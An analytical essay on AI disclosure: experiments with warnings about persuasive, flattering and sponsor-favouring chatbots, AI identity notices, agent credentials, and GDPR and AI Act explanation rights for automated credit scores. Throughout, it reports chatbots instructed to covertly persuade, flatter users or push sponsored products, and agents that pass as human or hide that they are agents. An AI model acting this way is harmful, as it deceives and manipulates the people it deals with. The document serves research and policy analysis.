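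The paper's title draws a sharper contrast than its data support. People who saw the warnings judged their own conduct slightly less favourably, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These differences were not significant, but they are not much smaller than the significant drop of 0.11 in performance trust. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and the intervals for these differences extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so an effect of that size is still possible. For willingness to make amends, the interval under the most severe warning stops at 0.09, which rules out an effect of 0.15. Because everyone talked to a flattering chatbot, the experiment also doesn't show how much influence the flattery had for a warning to undo.

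Even so, a regulator who asked these participants only how much they trusted the chatbot would conclude that the warning had worked, although the participants were still about as sure that they were right.

### Why one notice worked better than another

The purpose notice removed half of a chatbot's effect in one experiment. In another, the sponsorship label removed about a seventh of the effect, measured from the 20% of sponsored choices expected by chance. Sampling error probably does not explain the whole difference, because the intervals barely overlap. The label's interval goes up to 37% of the effect removed, and the purpose notice's goes down to 35%. No experiment has compared the two notices under the same conditions, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

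Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on Friestad and Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model, in which people resist persuasion when they recognise the attempt and the tactics behind it. A notice therefore adds little unless it reveals an intention that people have not already seen for themselves. Consistent with this, the purpose notice raised people's awareness that the chatbot was trying to influence them by 0.71 on a seven-point scale, while the identity notice did not significantly change it. But the researchers measured this awareness only after measuring the change in attitudes, so they cannot show that the awareness caused the resistance.

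The book experiment fits the theory less well. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot noticed any bias, so a warning should have given them plenty of new information. In the policy experiment, everybody knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and people without any notice already averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness. The theory therefore predicts that the notice would do more in the bookshop. Shoppers may expect every shop to promote something, so a warning tells them nothing new, even if they miss the promotion in a particular conversation. Nobody has tested this explanation.

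The content of the notices is a better candidate explanation. The policy card gave the chatbot's goal, direction and method, whereas the book warning said only that the chatbot would promote some of the books. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that such differences matter. They had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that the model had a bias, in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct. Others read a second warning, that its training data were skewed against their own party. Compared with no warning, the stronger version of the second warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, and the milder version by 23%. Both effects differed significantly from that of the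 first warning.

Yet a warning can work without describing the particular agent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which a general warning reduced the change in attitudes and beliefs by 45.9%. In the second experiment, a general and a specific warning lowered attitude change by nearly the same amount, 3.2 and 3.5 points. The two sets of findings are compatible if warnings work by telling people that the AI may be trying to change their minds, which a statement that it has flaws its makers are trying to fix does not do. If that is right, most of the policy card's effect came from the goal it stated, and the quoted instructions added little, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the card as a whole and cannot separate the effects of its parts.

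Attitudes may also be easier to protect than choices. A person who has read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion can set the slider close to where it was before, perhaps partly to avoid looking gullible, but a shopper has to pick some book. The software sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other, and someone who followed the chatbot's advice lost little. People who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. Shoppers might take a label more seriously if the sponsored product cost twice as much, and so might a tenant whose landlord's agent recommended a more expensive lease.

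To resist flattery, people have to argue against themselves, rather than defend what they already think as they do when arguing with a campaign's chatbot. The warning was also milder than the facts, because the banner stated only that the chatbot "may" take the user's side, when it had been instructed always to do so. Ibrahim and colleagues offer another explanation: flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and their warnings left that feeling intact.

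The timing of a notice could also matter. Most of these notices appeared before the conversation or stayed unchanged above it, while the AI influenced people sentence by sentence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that flags manipulative tactics as the AI uses them. The interface significantly reduced how far people's beliefs shifted and made them rate the agent as much less ethical and reliable. Such flags could have marked the caveats about unsponsored books, which a label on the sponsored ones cannot do.

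Finally, a notice is more useful to people who can act on it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short prompts that users could add when a chatbot's operator had told it to favour sponsored products. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The study tested models rather than shoppers, and most shoppers would not think to add such a prompt unless a notice suggested it.

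### Warnings that keep out good advice

DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful and to argue for the view that most academic economists hold. Their warnings therefore made people less likely to accept corrections that were probably sound. Without a warning, 34.4% of the people who strongly held a misconception gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. The people who read that warning also wrote more and argued more, which would count as healthy scepticism if the chatbot had been misleading them.

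The purpose notice has the same problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved, and their card reduced the movement for every policy, whether the case for it was good or bad. They did not test whether people could better tell strong arguments from weak ones. A health authority that used a chatbot to explain a vaccine would also have to disclose its purpose, and might persuade fewer people as a result. It might also lose goodwill. People who saw the purpose notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the identity notice, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, although both groups talked to the same chatbot.

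Purpose notices can still be worthwhile. It is sensible to discount an argument when the other side has an interest in it, as people do with salespeople, even if that sometimes means missing a bargain. But how much a notice reduces persuasion is, on its own, a poor measure of success. A better experiment would include some agents that argue for what is good for the user and some that argue against it, and would test whether a notice helps people tell them apart.

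Withholding notice of an AI's identity or purpose also harms trust if people later find out. In the experiment with the warning interface, trust in AI in general fell after the researchers explained the manipulation, both among people who had received warnings during the chat and among those who had not. The manipulation itself therefore seems to have caused most of the drop.

### Reasons for an identity notice that do not depend on persuasion

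The case for identity notices would be weak if it rested only on making people harder to persuade. Gallegos and colleagues argued in the 2025 preprint of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that even if a larger experiment found a small effect, persuasion should not be the main reason to require labels. The better reasons are respect for the person, fraud prevention and accountability.

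People give other people patience, sympathy and private information that they would not give a machine. Someone who gives these to a chatbot believing it is human has made that choice on a false basis, which the other side could have corrected with a line of text. She has grounds for complaint even if the conversation did her good. Ballot and colleagues falsely labelled an AI as human, and the label made a useful conversation work better, at least among the people who believed it. A health service that told the public the same lie might correct more false beliefs, but it would still be deceiving the people it served. Anyone who defends identity notices out of respect for people has to accept that the notices will sometimes make a beneficial AI less effective.

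This argument is strongest where people might not realize they are talking to an AI. If 98% of users can already tell, a notice corrects very few of them. But adding one takes almost no effort, and in a service with a million users, the other 2% is 20,000 people.

Fraud is a harder case. Jones Walker objects that people who impersonate a bank or a relative will not label their calls. The duty may still help indirectly, because an authority can prove that a call lacked a notice more easily than it can prove intent to defraud. But widespread compliance could also make fraud easier, because people who are used to honest agents announcing themselves may come to assume that an unannounced voice is human.

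An identity notice also helps people hold someone responsible. They learn from it that the AI cannot make promises on its own behalf, that a company is responsible for it, and that they may need to ask for a human. Brian Pace, the tenant with the leaking ceiling, knew that Liv was an AI and kept trying until he reached a person. If he had thought Liv was a member of staff, he might have assumed that somebody now knew about the leak. But he could not learn from the notice alone who could fix the leak.

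### Political advertising as a model for purpose notices

EU law already requires something close to a purpose notice for political advertising. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, a political advertisement must be recognisable as one and must name its sponsor. If personal data was used to target or deliver it, the people who see it must also be told the main parameters and the logic by which they were selected. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose the regulation as a template for persuasive AI. Because it does not govern AI chatbots, their proposal is to borrow its reasoning.

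A landlord's AI agent following this model might say, "I am an AI calling for your landlord, who has instructed me to get you to renew at a higher rent. I chose this offer based on your payment record." A tenant who hears this learns who is behind the call, what he wants and why she is getting this offer, whereas an identity notice would tell her only that the caller is an AI.

The model's weakness is that the deployer writes the notice. In the policy experiment, the notice was accurate because the researchers wrote both the chatbot's instructions and the card that quoted them. A landlord could write that the agent "helps tenants find the lease that suits them", which is vague enough to be hard to disprove. He would have a motive to do so, because an honest notice in the experiment halved the persuasion and turned people against the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a purpose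 notice can mislead if the deployer describes the purpose misleadingly, and conclude that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

Quoting the instructions word for word would leave the deployer less room for evasion, but instructions for a commercial agent can be far longer than the few lines on the researchers' card, and hardly anyone would read them. They also leave out any tendency the agent picked up in training. Participants also read on the card that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, but a deployer who had to publish such an order would delete it. Real notices would then lack what may have been the most alarming line on the card, and their effect could be smaller than the experiment suggests. The effect could shrink further as people got used to the notices, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also consider possible.

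An auditor would have to compare the notice with the agent's instructions and its behaviour in real conversations. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of both for shopping agents. They also propose measures that do not depend on anyone reading a notice, such as separating the system that recommends products from the one that sells advertising, or restricting the persuasive techniques an agent may use. One such restriction would be a ban on disparaging unsponsored products.

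## Agents that deal with people who do not know it

Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could tell that they were talking to a chatbot. A restaurant employee answering the phone may not be able to tell, and she did not choose the caller. Google's voice assistant Duplex, which phoned restaurants to book tables, said "um" and "ah" and passed as human. In calls like these, an identity notice gives people information they may not have, and deployers have more to lose by giving one.

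### How often people notice

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted by text with a human and an AI and had to pick the human. They could do this when the AI was ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but not reliably when it was GPT-4.5 or a Llama model instructed to play a particular kind of person.

People did better in the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where they could still identify the AI participants. One clue was that the AIs wrote much longer messages, although a single small model produced most of the longest ones. The AIs' short messages looked much like human ones, so an agent that sends three-line emails may be harder to spot, but neither experiment used emails. A recipient also couldn't rely on another AI to detect the agent, since the AI judges in the group chats were right only 46.9% of the time.

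The results for voices are also mixed. No speech system passed as human in *Human or Machine?* (2026), but the participants who knew least about AI were right in only 64.2% of cases, compared with 78.8% for those who knew most. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each listened to 16 clips of scam-call speech and classified 37.5% of them correctly overall. That is worse than guessing, yet the analysis also found that their ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart was about zero, which would normally produce a score near 50%. The most likely explanation is that most of the clips were artificial and listeners tended to answer "human". Participants with phishing training still got 9.6 of the 16 wrong on average. The sample is very small, and listening to clips is different from taking a call.

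Video agents are easier to recognise, at least for now. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of participants reported realising within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% reported never realising. They mentioned unnatural movement most often, followed by the voice. But the researchers asked afterwards how long it had taken participants to realise, so anyone who had not noticed could learn from the question that they had been talking to an AI.

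The judges in the text and voice tests were looking for an AI, but someone answering a phone usually isn't. Even a suspicious employee would make many mistakes. Suppose she judges 70% of callers correctly, whether they are human or AI, and 10 callers in 100 are AI agents. She will recognise seven of the agents but also mistake 27 of the 90 humans for AI, so about four in five of the callers she suspects will be human. With a reliable notice, she could identify the agents without suspecting the human callers.

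### What disclosure costs

In *Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019, Xueming Luo and three colleagues describe a field experiment in which they randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the paper's publisher, INFORMS. Some chatbots never disclosed that they were chatbots, some did so at the start and others did so later.

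Chatbots that did not disclose they were AI sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which on these figures puts the chatbot somewhat below an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity late in the call, but EU law requires disclosure by the first interaction. The loss was also smaller among customers who had used AI before, so the 2019 figure may overstate the loss today.

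A lost sale costs the company money, but customers lose something only if they needed the product, which sales figures don't measure.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half played against a human and half against a learning algorithm. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, which let them separate the effect of the partner from the effect of what participants believed about the partner.

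Participants cooperated slightly more with the algorithm (46% of the time) than with humans (41%). But believing that the partner was a bot, rightly or wrongly, lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. This drop was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, regardless of how the partner had behaved, and experience of a cooperative bot did not remove it later. Players who cooperated more with the bot also tended to earn more, so distrust probably cost players money. Telling another 190 people that they would be better off treating the bot as if it were human made no difference.

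Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of letting some machines hide that they are machines. Nobody can consent to this in a particular case, because asking permission would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is weak, because a jury at a blind audition knows that there is a screen and what it hides. EU disclosure rules make no exception for efficiency.

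### Feeling heard

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is supposed to protect them, but it sometimes makes the exchange worse for them. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separately varied who had written a message and who the recipient thought had written it. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. Outside raters thought the AI was better at offering emotional support without rushing into practical suggestions.

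The two effects seem to be about equally large. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes what is apparently the same experiment, and reports that people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were truthfully labelled. This suggests that disclosure removed the AI's advantage over the human.

Later research confirms that the label has an effect. In nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, cited in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, 6,282 participants found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a replication, possibly part of the same work, in which people also found supposedly human replies less empathic the more they suspected an AI had edited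 them.

As the title of that last paper states, people choose human empathy even though they rate the AI's higher, so they evidently care who is listening. A company that hides the AI on its support line takes that choice away from them, even if it could argue from these findings that saying nothing is kinder.

### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied people who disclose that they have used AI in their own work. Someone who sends an agent to deal with others is in a similar position, because the recipient may judge that person as well as the agent. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, summarised their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for their employer, the University of Arizona. Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in a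 firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Adding that a human had reviewed the output did not prevent the drop.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tested an explanation for the loss of trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter dismissing a colleague. Those who saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than those who saw no mention of AI (average scores of 2.38 and 2.81, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations). These participants also found his way of working less typical, and him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think he seemed less committed and less authentic because his way of working seemed less typical, and that the penalty could fade as AI use becomes normal. The study did not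 manipulate these impressions, so it is uncertain which came first, and people may particularly resent the use of AI for a dismissal letter. A second experiment by the same researchers gave similar results, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

Disclosure does not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust in news articles but that some other disclosures did not. In a short review, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports both positive and negative effects in advertising, and notes that the evidence it covers comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

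### When silence pays

Ober reports that trust fell most when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Whether a company benefits from staying silent therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If admitting to AI lowers trust in the company by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 30 (both numbers are invented), silence loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20/30, or two in three. More human-sounding voices lower that chance. Fines and complaints add to the harm from exposure, and if the total harm were equivalent to losing 100 points, silence would be better for the company only if the chance of exposure were below one in five.

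A company that discloses voluntarily may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A legal duty removes this disadvantage if both companies obey it, but it doesn't prevent the loss of trust, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary.

### What products do by default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are AI. The paper summarises this as most agents not disclosing by default, which goes beyond its evidence because the researchers read documents and did not test the agents. Some agents may identify themselves even though no document mentions it. The data also predate the EU duty by seven months, so they cannot show how many providers now break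 it.

Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents. These platforms generally leave it to the business to inform the people its agent deals with. Article 50(1) puts this duty on the provider, but a platform could argue that the business is the provider because it builds the agent and runs it under its own name. A small company that assembles an agent from a template may not realise that it has taken on this role.

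Websites, like the restaurant employee, may not be able to tell that they are dealing with an agent. A browser normally sends each site a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents have stable strings and published internet address ranges, so a site can recognise them. Six use strings resembling Chrome's and home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary visitors. Browser Use, a developer, advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

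This has already led to disputes. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has defended ignoring the files that websites use to tell automated visitors what not to access, arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". A shop might reply that it wants to know which visitors are software, whoever sent them.

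*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes building disclosure into the underlying models. A model could play any role its operator chose, such as a customer support agent, but would answer truthfully whenever someone asked whether it was an AI or a human. The European Commission encourages model providers to take measures of this kind, although Article 50 does not bind them as model providers. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies could change how most agents on the market behave. However, the proposal helps only people who ask, and an employee who suspects nothing has no reason to.

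### How an agent could prove who it is

A statement such as "I am an AI calling for Ms Rossi" is hard to check, though anyone can make it. A credential is a digital record that lets the other side check it. For example, if Ms Rossi's agent wants to book a table through a restaurant's website, the restaurant could use a credential to check that the agent is acting for her.

Someone must first issue the credential, and in the simplest arrangement the agent's developer does so. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that worked this way. It signs every request to a website with a secret key, and the site can verify the signature with a matching public key that OpenAI publishes. An outside body could also vouch for the agent by issuing an electronic attestation, which would be held in an EU digital identity wallet or one of the proposed European Business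 Wallets. The European Commission does not name a body that would do this for agents.

The restaurant then needs to know what the credential proves. ChatGPT Agent's signature confirms only that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. It does not identify Ms Rossi or prove that she agreed to a €40 deposit. An attestation in a wallet could state that this agent acts for Ms Rossi and, until midnight, may book a table for four and pay up to €40. The restaurant would then know whom to hold to the booking.

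Checking an agent's credential requires software. A website can verify a signature automatically, and *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a registry where one agent can look up another's cryptographic identifier and capabilities before dealing with it. An employee on the phone can do neither unless her phone or booking system checks the credential and displays the result. Otherwise, she has to take the agent's spoken notice on trust.

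The hardest case is an agent without a credential. An unsigned request may come from a person, from an honest agent whose developer has not adopted signatures, or from an agent that is hiding what it is. Until most honest agents carry credentials, a missing one will reveal little about the sender. A restaurant that refused all unsigned requests would turn away nearly all its customers. It could accept unsigned requests for ordinary bookings and ask for confirmation by phone for large parties, but that would not reveal which callers were human. If it demanded proof of identity from everyone, people would have to give up some privacy to reserve a table.

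### Fraudsters

A duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI does not protect them from fraudsters, who ignore it. The small experiment with scam-call clips suggests that if a criminal used an AI voice to impersonate a bank, many victims might not be able to tell it from a human one.

Credentials are somewhat more useful here, because they let the real bank prove its identity. If every call from the bank showed a verified name, customers could learn to distrust calls without one. But a credential only shows who is responsible for an agent, and that party can be dishonest. A fraudster could set up a company and get a genuine attestation in its name, or steal an honest firm's key. He could also use an AI voice and claim to be human, so nobody would expect an agent's credential from him. A customer who hangs up and calls the bank on the number printed on her card is protected in all these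 cases, without needing to know whether the caller was an AI.

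## Being told that an AI took part in a decision, and why

Article 50(1) of the AI Act does not require people to be told about an AI system that scores them without interacting with them. Suppose Marta, who lives in the EU, applies on a bank's website for a loan of €8,000. The bank sends her details to a credit agency, whose software returns a score of 33. The bank's system rejects anyone who scores below 45, so Marta gets a refusal by email. Nobody at either company has looked at her application. Her rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and partly from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

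### Before the decision

Marta's first rights arise when she fills in the form. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a company that collects data from her must tell her if it will use the data for the kind of automated decision that Article 22 covers. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the decision could mean for her. Article 14 requires the same of a company that gets its data elsewhere, as the credit agency does. Because there is no result to explain yet, she can learn only how the companies treat applicants in general.

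Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. But companies may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person explain her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The bank will probably argue that it needs a quick automated check to offer loans online. If that argument holds, Marta cannot object to the automation itself, but she can insist that an employee look at her case.

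### When a score counts as the decision

To contest the refusal, Marta needs to know why she got 33 points. The bank could say it doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores, and the agency could say it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with this problem in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case named after a German credit agency. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person (quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox). Otherwise SCHUFA, which knew the reasons for the score, would have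 had no duty to give them.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so *SCHUFA* clearly covers a bank with a fixed cut-off like Marta's. It is less clear whether it covers a bank that gives the score a third of the weight and has an employee consider the rest. Marta can ask the agency to explain the score and the bank to explain its cut-off.

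### What a meaningful explanation contains

Article 15 lets her ask at any time, and the companies normally have a month to answer. The leading case on what they must tell her is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

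The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain the assessment that led to CK losing her contract, not a calculation that looked better. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of her data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't avoid explaining a decision by saying that its system is too complicated. For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

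Here is an invented example of how such an answer could help Marta. Everyone starts with 20 points. The agency adds 3 points for each full year at the current address, up to 30 points. It adds 25 points if the applicant has missed no payments in the past three years, or 10 if she has missed one. Its file on Marta lists one year at her address and one missed payment, so her score is 20 + 3 + 10 = 33.

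A good explanation would tell Marta that she would have scored 45 with five years at her address, and 48 with no missed payment. She has lived in the same building for six years, but she moved to another flat on the same floor last year, and the agency recorded this as a new address. If the agency counts all six years, her score rises to 20 + 18 + 10 = 48, above the bank's cut-off.

An explanation that mentioned only the missed payment would also have been true, but it would have hidden the mistake. The Court did not say which change a company should mention when several would have altered the outcome, so Marta should also ask for a copy of her data, which Article 15 entitles her to, and check it line by line. She may need answers from both companies, since the agency might not know the bank's cut-off.

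CK's case also raised the problem of how a person can check that an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over twelve months. The CJEU did not give her a right to all of this. It said she could use her right of access to check her own data, but it left decisions about other people's data to the authorities and courts. Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones is a separate and harder problem.

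### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not tell CK more without revealing a trade secret. An Austrian law supported this position, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a company's business secrets.

The CJEU ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance like this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. So if the credit agency claims secrecy and refuses to tell Marta how it treats addresses, the authority or court decides how much it must tell her.

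This is a sensible division of labour, but it can be slow, and few people would persist for years over a phone contract, as CK did. She won a final ruling in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although it had sent CK nothing new. She went back to court, and the CJEU answered that court's questions only in February 2025, more than five years after she had won.

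### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 22 has not changed, although the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Someone like Marta can still argue that the bank could have had an employee decide, but the proposal would have taken that argument away.

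By March 2026 the governments negotiating in the Council of the EU seemed to have dropped this change from their draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The package was still not law in late November, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported then that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position. The security firm usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

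The changes to Article 15 may be the more serious threat to explanations, because people use that article to request them. The omnibus could let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, which reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. The researchers applied the amendments to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked how the platform's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose data and information about some of its automated decisions. The researchers argue that such cases would become harder to win.

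The Council's version looks milder. It would let a company treat a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. Marta's single request would be safe under the Council's wording, but under the Commission's, the bank might argue that she was really preparing a lawsuit.

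### What the AI Act adds

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those used in areas such as recruitment and education. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to Marta's case.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for interpreting the system's output and using it properly. These must include the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its results. Marta never sees these instructions, but the bank can hardly explain a score to her if it doesn't understand it.

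Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. Marta would learn that the system is in use, but not why it scored her as it did.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, the duty falls on the deployer and also covers decisions in which a human took part. This wider coverage is its main advantage over the GDPR. If an employee at the bank had read Marta's file and refused her partly because of the score, Article 22 might not apply, but Article 86 could. The guide calls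 the two rights cumulative, which slightly overstates their overlap, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 also raises the problem that *SCHUFA* solved for the GDPR. It covers decisions "taken by the deployer", and a bank that only buys scores might argue that the agency is the deployer because it uses the AI system. The agency would reply that it made no decision about the loan. A court could close this gap by reasoning as in *SCHUFA*, but the AI Act uses different terms, so the outcome is uncertain.

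### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through a separate part of the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). It delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms.

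| Provision | Position in the Act | Start date for loan scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2): Annex III systems are high-risk | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13: information for the deployer | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11): notice to the affected person | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86: explanation on request | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026, on its face |

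Marta could therefore argue that the right to an explanation is already in force. The lawmakers specified which sections they were postponing and did not include Article 86, though they could have. The article also refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The bank's argument is stronger than it first appears. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a loan-scoring system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the provider also has no duty to give the bank the information it would need to explain a decision. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market before the new start date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers such as banks, only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this would exempt the bank from Article 86 now and for as long as it keeps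 using the same system without major changes, possibly for years after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

But the literal reading seems too broad, because it would also exempt high-risk systems from the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, while an ordinary helpdesk chatbot has to comply. The unofficial guide at compliancehub.wiki assumes instead that Article 50(1) already applies to a high-risk recruitment tool that chats with candidates. A court that agreed might read Article 111(2) as covering only the duties in Chapter III, and Article 86 would then apply to older systems too. Until the CJEU decides, Marta can cite Article 86 in her letter, but she should base her case on the GDPR.

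### Making a complaint

Marta should first write to both companies. She can ask the agency to correct her address history and explain her score, and ask the bank for a human review with the corrected score. If either refuses or doesn't reply, she can complain to the national data protection authority, which can order a company to hand over all the information needed for an investigation. She can also go to court and claim compensation for any damage.

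For a breach of the AI Act, she would complain to a market surveillance authority instead. That may be difficult in some countries. When FPF updated its timeline after the omnibus, only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of the contact point for these authorities, and several had not yet appointed the authorities themselves.

### Rules in the United States

If Marta lived in the United States, an older federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, would entitle her to the specific main reasons for the refusal, whether a human or a machine made the decision. She would not have to show that the decision was automated, which causes much of the difficulty in Europe.

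Some states have added rules on automated decisions in general. California's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to notify people beforehand, explain the logic and the outcome on request, and let people opt out or, under one exception, appeal to a human. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about loans, but California's privacy law exempts most of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the regulations will matter more for decisions about jobs than for decisions about loans.

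They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business cannot avoid them just by having an employee approve the result. The employee must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it alongside other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the GDPR's "solely", but outsiders will still find it hard to check how carefully an employee analysed the output.

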